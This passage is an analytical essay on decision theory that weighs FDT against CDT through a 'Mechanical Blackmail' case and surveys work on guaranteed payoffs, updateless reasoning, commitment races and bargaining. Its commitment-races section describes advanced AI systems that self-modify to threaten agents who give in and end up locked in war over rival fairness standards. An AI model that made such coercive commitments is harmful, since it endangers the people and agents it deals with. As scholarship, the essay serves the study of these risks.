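Both are right about the arithmetic, though James's point partly explains why the intuition is so strong. Nobody has met a blackmailer who is wrong about refusers less than once in a million times, so a reader who pictures a real blackmailer is probably picturing one an FDT agent would pay. But Mechanical Blackmail allows an error rate of 0.09%, and according to FDT, the man with the letter should still refuse.

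Schwarz says that he finds refusal insane in this case and that Yudkowsky and Soares find payment irrational. He says neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, and he doesn't claim to have refuted anybody with the case.

### Guaranteed payoffs and the bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to replace the intuition with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what situation you are in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy this, because an agent with no uncertainty doesn't need a theory of how to handle it.

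The man with the letter knows that the program is running and how much he would lose by paying or by refusing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs he should therefore pay, regardless of what he would have committed to beforehand.

MacAskill illustrates the principle with the case of the bomb in the left-hand box. In his version, the right-hand box costs $100, and the predictor, who died long ago, ran a simulation of the agent and left a note explaining her prediction. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, so taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless the agent's death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. An FDT agent who thinks death is less bad than that takes the left-hand box, even with the bomb in it. MacAskill considers this much less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

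One might object that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world, but MacAskill replies that we could write a very similar principle for people who are almost certain. He could also replace the bomb example with an ordinary mistaken threat, since the agent who has received the letter is just as sure of his situation.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box and the real agent sees a bomb, then the prediction wasn't about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. He can take the right-hand box without violating his policy for an empty left-hand box, and even supporters of FDT would tell him to. The case is a problem for them only if the predictor worked out what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Mechanical Blackmail doesn't have this ambiguity, because the blackmailer predicts how the target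 will respond to the letter.

### Judging a choice by what was likely beforehand

The researcher Abram Demski, in comments on MacAskill's essay, rejects Guaranteed Payoffs as a principle for someone who has already learned how things turned out. He judges a policy by its expected result under the prior, meaning the probabilities before the agent observed anything. Under the prior, going left is nearly certain to save $100. He compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational.

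The comparison to a gambler who has lost his money fits the agent's choice of a policy better than his choice with the bomb in front of him. The gambler can't get his money back by changing his mind, but the man with the blackmail letter hasn't yet lost his $1,000,000 and can keep nearly all of it by paying.

Another commenter's example deals with this by letting the gambler back out. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 if you call it correctly and lose $1 if you don't. If you lose, you can back out without penalty, but if you win, she pays only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average, and someone who would back out gains nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, every loser should back out, so she never pays people who follow it if she predicts them correctly.

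This shows that the principle has a drawback, but MacAskill could agree and still say that a person who has just lost should keep his dollar. Paying the dollar is also easier to accept than refusing blackmail, because it is only $1 and many people feel that the loser owes it to the other side, while a blackmail victim doesn't owe anyone a refusal.

MacAskill also objects that judging choices by your prior, the beliefs you started with, can lead to absurd results. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tried both and prefer hummus. If you choose what was best by your earlier beliefs, you order avocado. Demski replies that the prior is for comparing policies, and that a policy can take later information into account. By your earlier beliefs, ordering whichever you turn out to like is a better policy than ordering avocado whatever happens, so you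 order hummus.

Demski's answer also implies that updating on what you observe can give the wrong policy when the policy affects what you observe. For example, a policy of paying when a blackmail letter comes affects whether one comes. You can take what you learn about which sandwich you like as given, because your policy doesn't affect it. He therefore asks for every decision problem to include a "construction", a definite way in which agents get into the situation, and he judges agents by how they do in the whole construction. In blackmail, the construction includes the blackmailer's prediction.

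Demski observes that, in single-player games, his standard amounts to dropping the requirement that a strategy be optimal in every subgame. That requirement excluded the equilibrium in which the blackmailer leaves a refuser alone. MacAskill can accept all of this as an account of which policy was best and still ask why a man who knows that a letter has come should care how unlikely it was. Demski replies that this is what following the best policy means, so the dispute returns to premise 2.

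### Whether the victim could be the prediction

If the blackmailer predicts her victim by imagining or simulating him, his thoughts as he reads the letter might be part of her prediction. dxu, the commenter from the Son-of-CDT discussion, used this idea against Schwarz. On dxu's account, the story of a man with a blackmail letter could be about the real man or about a hypothetical version of him whose response determines whether the real man gets a letter. If he refuses, he is probably hypothetical, and his refusal keeps the real man from getting one.

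Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thinks he understands dxu's point but finds no argument that it matters to rational choice.

The idea is easier to defend if the blackmailer runs a conscious simulation that can't tell it is one. Then the man has an ordinary uncertainty about which of two conscious beings he is. But an agent who follows CDT can then also have a reason to refuse, for example if there is one simulation and both it and the real man care only about how much the real man loses.

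If he expects the real man to pay, the simulation and the real man both see a letter, so he gives himself an even chance of being either. If he is the simulation, refusing saves the real man $1,000, but if he is the real man, it costs him an extra $999,000, so he pays. If he expects the real man to refuse, the simulation always sees a letter and the real man sees one only 0.09% of the time, so he is almost certainly the simulation. If he pays, the real man will get a letter, refuse and lose $1,000,000, so he refuses. Either expectation leads him to do what he expects the real man to do, much as the original game has two equilibria.

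The argument needs several things that most blackmail lacks. A comment on MacAskill's essay points out that a predictor might be accurate without simulating anybody. The commenter adds that one could claim any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must also be conscious, but this is a large claim to rest a decision on. A blackmailer who predicts a man's response by reading his letters and asking his friends about him has probably not created another person.

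The simulation also has to care about the real man. Another commenter, who mostly defends updateless decision theory, considers someone who cares only about himself, whichever of the two he is. If he is the simulation, he will cease to exist as soon as he has chosen, so his choice makes no difference to him. If he is real, taking the left-hand box will kill him, so he should take the right-hand one. Updateless decision theory can't produce this answer, because it defines an agent's preferences over whole histories of the world and has no way to mark one person in them as "me".

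A third participant objects that before he opened his eyes, even this selfish person would have wanted to bind himself to going left. The defender of updateless decision theory agrees, but imagines the selfish person replying that he did not bind himself, so it is rational for him to go right. The defender admits to having no answer unless such selfish values are somehow mistaken. A selfish man who has received a blackmail letter could equally well reply that a commitment would have been good, but that he doesn't have to act as though he had made one.

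### Judging the act and the person separately

MacAskill proposes using CDT to evaluate everything, including acts, rules, characters and dispositions, and accepting that the verdicts can differ, a view he calls Global CDT. On this view, paying a blackmailer can be the right act, while a disposition to refuse can still be the right one to have if blackmailers can detect it.

MacAskill compares this with the distinction between a standard of success and a method for achieving it. A chess player wins by checkmate, but plays better by following rules of thumb about developing pieces than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure would serve an agent best over a lifetime. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so he finds it odd to treat them as rivals to such a procedure.

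People sometimes call a case like the refuser's "rational irrationality". MacAskill objects that this makes one thing sound both rational and irrational. He would say that the refusal is irrational and the disposition behind it is rational.

This account works well for a man whose disposition is already fixed. If he is too proud to pay, we can say that his pride was worth having even though it has now led him to do something foolish. The account is less useful to a man who is still making up his mind, because he can't both be a refuser, as the first verdict recommends, and pay, as the second does. If he pays, he was never a refuser, and a good predictor would have known that.

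Demski objects to the separation for a similar reason. He thinks that the best decision procedure should follow the best policies, and that the best policies should consist of the best acts. He also points out that a CDT agent choosing a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over CDT, whereas an FDT agent would choose FDT. Demski keeps the agreement between levels that MacAskill gives up, but to do so he has to count refusing a $1 demand and being ruined as a best act.

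### Calling it commitment theory

The argument has continued on the forums where much of it began. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* appeared in August 2025, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* in June 2026. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposed a compromise. Its author suggests that supporters of FDT have been studying something other than rational choice and should give their subject a different name.

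The proposal starts from blackmail by a near-perfect predictor, where everyone agrees that you should commit beforehand to refusing if you can. Since there are many such situations, the author proposes making a single "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, so that you don't need to foresee the particular threat. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how to make your future self choose irrationally when that would benefit you.

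Under this reframing, Schwarz, Parfit and MacAskill may be right that refusing is irrational for the man with the letter, and they need not claim that he can affect a prediction the blackmailer has already made. But they would have to form a lasting attachment to acting against their own theory's advice, strong enough to hold when it matters most. Supporters of FDT keep nearly all of their practical advice, including advice to take the bomb, but give up the claim that following it is rational. The author thinks that the supporters of FDT are closer to the truth and that the reframing fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it is meant to set aside.

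The post quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement is about what words like "right" mean. The new name may help with that part. A defender of CDT and a defender of FDT could agree on every fact about the refuser, and that he should have committed to refusing, and differ only over whether to call his refusal rational.

The great commitment gives a blackmail victim a reason to refuse only if he made it in time. A victim who didn't still has to decide whether to pay, and under functional decision theory (FDT) he should refuse, because FDT doesn't require an earlier commitment. The author thinks this difference hardly matters for people who commit early, since nobody has studied their earlier selves closely enough to exploit it.

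The author also calls it a tautology that the great commitment is good to make. It nearly is one, if making the commitment has no drawback in itself and we judge it beforehand. But it doesn't follow that the commitment is good to keep. A person who made it last year and has now received a blackmail letter can ask why he shouldn't break it, just as Pruss's agent could drop a mere policy of refusing.

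In the author's retelling of the bomb case, the agent reaches for the safe box and finds he can't take it, because he would hate himself for betraying his past self. The author compares this to telling yourself to get up early and then doing it, and admits that nobody knows whether this would work when your life is at stake. If self-hatred is what stops him, the great commitment is an internal penalty, like pride. It makes refusal rational even under CDT, but in Mechanical Blackmail the self-hatred would have to be worse for him than losing $999,000. If it is weaker, he needs another reason to keep his word, and premise 2 is the only one given.

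## When the blackmailer can commit too

In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer responds to her prediction of what the victim would do, so only the victim has a reason to bind himself. But the blackmailer could also commit, before learning anything about the victim, to running the program whatever she predicts, and tell him so. Refusing then can't prevent the threat, and a victim who believes her does better to pay.

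The table shows how the result depends on who commits and who sees the commitment. A victim in the table who hasn't committed follows causal decision theory (CDT).

| Commitments | What happens | Blackmailer | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | Threat, then payment | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| He commits to refusing, and she sees this in time | No threat | $0 | $0 |
| She commits to threatening, and he sees this in time | Threat, then payment | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
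| Both commit, and neither sees the other's commitment in time | Threat, then refusal | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

If both want to commit, whoever commits first and is seen to do so ends up $1,000 better off than if the other had committed first. If both commit because neither sees the other do so in time, each loses $1,000,000.

The blackmailer gains nothing by committing against someone who would have paid anyway. She gains only from people who would refuse a blackmailer who predicts their choice but would pay one who has committed. She loses as much from one person who refuses despite her commitment as she gains from a thousand of these people.

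The victim takes a similar risk if he commits without knowing whether the blackmailer already has. The chance that she has must be below the usual threshold of *r* / *L*, which is 0.1% here but two thirds on Soares and Fallenstein's figures. Their blackmailer, if he cares only about his average payoff, needs just over 60% of would-be refusers to give in. A large demand therefore makes it easier for both sides to justify committing without knowing whether the other has.

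### Blackmailers who ignore predictions

Functional decision theory (FDT) advises paying a blackmailer who threatens everyone, whether or not she predicts they will pay. Her threat doesn't depend on what the victim would do, so FDT gives the same advice as causal decision theory (CDT).

Often the victim won't know which kind of blackmailer he faces. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study this problem in a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor goes straight if he expects her to swerve in response, and swerves if he expects her to go straight regardless. A "crazy" predictor goes straight whatever she would do. If Alice always goes straight, she loses 10 against a crazy predictor and nothing against a normal one. If she swerves whenever the predictor goes straight, both kinds go straight and she loses 1. Always going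 straight is therefore better only if the chance of a crazy predictor is below one in ten. For the victim in Mechanical Blackmail, the limit is again one in a thousand.

But if victims pay blackmailers who ignore predictions, a blackmailer has a reason to start ignoring them. What the victim should do then depends on why she ignores them. If she committed to it because she predicted that people like him would give in, she would not have committed had his output for committed blackmailers been "refuse". Under FDT he should then refuse, for the same reason that he refuses an ordinary predictor. If she would have committed anyway, out of rage or because she never thought about how victims would respond, he should pay.

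She can reply by ignoring this second prediction too. He can then adopt a policy of refusing blackmailers who do that because they expect it to work, and so on indefinitely. A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes the same regress in Chicken, using an imaginary program called HawkBot that always goes straight. Swerving for HawkBot gives other players a reason to become one, but a player who refuses to swerve for it is more or less a HawkBot himself, and two HawkBots crash when they meet. The commenter concludes that neither swerving nor refusing to swerve can be right.

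In Mechanical Blackmail, either side does better to give way if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the other will never give way. So each side wants to appear to have stopped responding to the other, and the most convincing way to do that is to actually stop.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers what happens when both sides understand the advantage of committing. He writes about advanced AI systems, but his argument applies to any agent that chooses only by expected consequences and doesn't care whether someone's past bad behaviour created its options. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, and expects the one that commits first to have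 great control over the other.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on the date. A victim who signs a contract in April can count as first even if the blackmailer decides in March, provided the blackmailer foresaw the contract and took it into account.

This gives the victim a reason to commit before he learns much. Once he knows that the blackmailer has committed, he will want to pay, so he may prefer to bind himself before he finds out. Even thinking carefully about her incentives could convince him that she has probably committed, which would weaken his resolve. But if he stops thinking to avoid this, he also loses the chance to discover that his commitment is a bad one.

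In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into war.

The two solutions define a fair division differently. Suppose two agents can share 100 units, but the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. The first could get 100 and the second 50, so they receive about 67 and 33. If the first agent insists on 67 and the second on 50, their demands add up to 117, and each sees the other as a bully.

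One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that all of them would benefit if they all waited until they knew more, but each benefits from committing early. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that a program may be able to make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and that others may find its commitment easier to believe than a person's. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and imagines how badly this could have gone if she could have committed to it.

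A third objection is that any agent who falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. He says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

The figures for Mechanical Blackmail are somewhat reassuring, because a careful agent wouldn't risk $1,000,000 to save $1,000 unless it was almost sure the other side hadn't committed. But an agent in a hurry to commit has had little time to form a good estimate of how likely that is.

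### Bargainers who can back down

The economist Vincent Crawford modelled incompatible commitments in 1982. According to Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), he was the first to formalize Schelling's picture of bargaining as a struggle to convince the other side that one is committed. Crawford assumed, as Dutta explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), that a bargainer can revoke a commitment at a cost the other side doesn't know. He showed that the two sides can fail to agree, and that if high costs of backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance that they will.

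A simplified example shows why even weak commitments guarantee a risk of failure. Two people are dividing $100, and each can try to commit to a share. Each attempt has a 10% chance of holding. If only one holds, the other person accepts the remainder. If neither holds, they split the money equally. If both hold and the shares total more than $100, they get nothing.

Suppose your opponent tries to commit to $50. If you do the same, you always get $50. If you try for $90, you get it 9% of the time, get nothing 1% of the time and get $50 otherwise, for an average of $53.10. Trying for $90 is better because her commitment will probably fail. If she tries for $90 too, you average $49.50 by trying for $90 and $45.90 by trying for $50. So both of you try for $90, and 1% of the time you both get nothing. If each attempt had a 90% chance of holding instead of 10%, trying for $90 against an opponent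 who wants $50 would average only $13.10, and you would do better to try for $50.

Unlike Kokotajlo's agents, Crawford's bargainers can sometimes retreat after seeing that their demands conflict. They also lose only the gains they were bargaining over, whereas a collision in Mechanical Blackmail costs each side $1,000,000 they already had. But Crawford's result shows that two intelligent people who understand the game can still risk a collision if they are unsure how firmly the other is committed.

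Pei finds a more hopeful result for people who bargain repeatedly. In his model, two players divide something in every period. Both can stay flexible or give up a little of their payoff to commit to a demand, and they lose that period's gains if their demands are incompatible. If they play only once, nobody commits to less than the whole amount, because a smaller demand does worse than sometimes demanding everything and otherwise staying flexible. But if each division becomes the starting point for the next, and the players are patient, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. Players are less willing to give way because doing so sets a precedent against them.

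Pei shows only that such equilibria exist, and wasteful ones exist as well. His model also requires the players to have something worth dividing in every period. A blackmailer and her victim have nothing to divide, and in Mechanical Blackmail they meet only once.

### Whether updateless reasoning avoids the race

An updateless agent might seem safe from this problem, because it chooses a whole policy by its prior beliefs and learning something can't tempt it away from that policy. In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky says that a rational agent should never have to avoid information, unless somebody is willing to lose something to punish it for learning. The agent can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted.

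Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but thinks this only moves the difficulty to deciding in advance which actions should depend on which information. If the victim's policy is to pay whenever he sees that a blackmailer has committed, he avoids ruin but encourages blackmailers to commit. If his policy is to ignore their commitments, he discourages them but faces ruin whenever one commits anyway. Which policy is better depends on how many blackmailers he thinks would be deterred and how many would commit anyway. No rule is right for all prior beliefs, and two updateless agents who start with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies.

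Kokotajlo makes the related point that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so an agent in a race has a reason to do it as soon as possible, even though its beliefs are still poor. He resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to it.

Another commenter asks how updateless agents can race, since they work out what their decisions were always going to be rather than making them at a particular moment. Soto replies that neither agent knows its own decision in advance, because each would have to finish simulating the other first. While they are still working it out, one of them can commit early, but it will have thought less.

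A third suggestion is to be updateless about observations but not about the results of one's own calculations. Thinking would then never disadvantage an agent by its own standards, so the agent would have no reason to stop thinking early. The commenter who proposes this accepts that such an agent would lose in some unusual problems. Soto's main worry is that other agents might not follow the same rule and could exploit those who do.

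The most practical proposal in the discussion is to go straight against a committed opponent in Chicken just often enough that he wishes he had coordinated instead. In Mechanical Blackmail, the victim would refuse a committed blackmailer about one time in a thousand, like the agent with the device that blocks payment at random. This policy leaves the victim better off if just over half of the blackmailers who would threaten a payer can be deterred. Always refusing leaves him better off only if more than 99.9% of them can be deterred.

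This is a large improvement if she can't foresee the draw. Soto doubts that anyone would want to go straight after learning that the other driver certainly will, unless they care about fairness for its own sake. He also points out that the opponent might have a further policy of punishing people who do this. He accepts that practical measures may help a great deal, and perhaps make the problem negligible, although no theoretical solution works for every set of prior beliefs.

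Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid such losses. Soto doubts that intelligence is enough. It helps with a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but beating a copy of yourself doesn't get easier as you improve. As agents become better at coordinating, they also become better at finding ways to take a little more for themselves.

### Letting a commitment respond to new ideas

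Macé and colleagues address the danger that an agent commits before it has thought of something important. Suppose Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to always go straight and expects every predictor to swerve. Then one goes straight, and it occurs to her that this predictor might be crazy.

A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan, but an open-minded one asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them. It then follows the policy that would have been best given those revised beliefs. If Alice decides the probability should have been more than one in ten, she swerves. She still judges policies from the beginning of the game, so she isn't simply reacting to what she has just seen.

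But a normal predictor can exploit this. He foresees that if he goes straight, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he goes straight. Macé and colleagues also define a version that revises its plan only when doing so can't lead to this kind of exploitation. In the example, that version makes Alice go straight even when swerving is best by her revised beliefs. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised beliefs, and they prefer the second.

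A refuser in Mechanical Blackmail would be especially easy to exploit. If he has never thought of blackmailers who ignore predictions, a letter may bring them to mind. Giving them a probability just over 0.1% is enough for him to conclude that he should pay, so a blackmailer who foresees this sends the letter.

The topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, presents the idea as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating, and lists his 2024 defence of the approach. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) made a more ambitious proposal, that a superintelligent agent could avoid the other side's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might stop a small conflict between commitments from growing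 into a disaster.

Other recent work makes commitments conditional on each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no unconditional commitment by one player leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players can cooperate if each commits to doing so on condition that the other does too, and both then do better than under mutual defection. A blackmailer has less reason to accept a similar arrangement, because she would give up the payments she hopes for. She would want it only if she thought a collision was otherwise fairly likely.

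Programs that can read each other's code could easily make conditional commitments, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the ability to simulate another agent can also make new threats possible. It mentions safe Pareto improvements, which are restrictions on commitments that can't leave any party worse off. For example, the blackmailer and her victim might agree in advance that the program will do only $100,000 of damage to each of them, while both continue to act as if it would do $1,000,000. Threats and refusals would then be the same, but collisions would cost a tenth as much. It's hard to keep acting that way, because a victim who knows that refusal will cost him only $100,000 may be more willing to refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

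### Telling blackmail from a hard bargain

Anyone who plans to refuse blackmail has to recognize it. Suppose a seller owns a machine part that is useless to her but worth $1,000,000 to a buyer. She commits to selling it for $999,000 and nothing less. If he accepts, he gains $1,000 and she gains $999,000. If he refuses, neither gains anything.

In some ways this looks like blackmail. The seller would lose by carrying out her commitment, since she would be turning down good offers, and she made it only because she expects the buyer to give in. But unlike a blackmail victim, who is ruined if he refuses, a buyer who refuses is as well off as if he had never met the seller.

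Two questions separate most cases. If the target refuses, is he worse off than if the other person had never got involved? And does acting on his refusal leave her worse off, so that her only reason to do it is to influence him?

| Case | Worse off if he refuses? | Costly for her to act on his refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | Yes | Yes |
| A builder will sue over an unpaid bill, and expects to win | Yes | No |
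| The seller holds out for $999,000 | No | Yes |
| The seller first buys the last available part, so that he can't, and then holds out for $999,000 | Yes | Yes |

Refusing the builder won't deter him, because he would sue anyway. The last case is harder to classify. The seller has something to sell and the buyer can still gain by paying her, but he would have been better off if she had stayed away. Whether she has harmed him depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people can disagree about that.

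A buyer who follows FDT doesn't need a definition of blackmail, only an estimate of how the price depends on his policy and how much he would lose by refusing. Suppose a flexible seller predicts the highest price he would accept. If he would accept $999,000, she charges it and he gains $1,000. If he refuses to pay more than $500,000, she charges that and he gains $500,000. If a seller won't go below $999,000 whatever he does, refusing loses him only the $1,000 he would have gained. Refusing is therefore the better policy unless more than 99.8% of sellers are that inflexible. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is a mistake if just 0.1% of blackmailers are similarly unresponsive to the victim's policy. An extreme offer is much safer to refuse than blackmail because the person refusing it has so little to lose.

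The definition matters more to someone with a commitment device, which has to be set in advance to block some demands and allow others. It also matters when both sides mean to resist bullying. The seller may see the buyer's limit of $500,000 as a threat to destroy a valuable trade unless she gives him half its value. If she sincerely thinks $600,000 is fair and both have committed to their positions, they lose the whole $1,000,000, just as Kokotajlo's two AI systems go to war over different ideas of fairness.

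The proposal to go straight just often enough in Chicken would limit this loss. The buyer could accept a price of $600,000 slightly less than five times in six. The seller would then average a little under $500,000, so she would gain nothing by asking for more than he considers fair, and an honest disagreement would ruin about one trade in six instead of all of them. At a price of $999,000, he would refuse about half the time. This works only if the seller believes he will walk away when the draw goes against her, and has not committed herself to punishing buyers who do.
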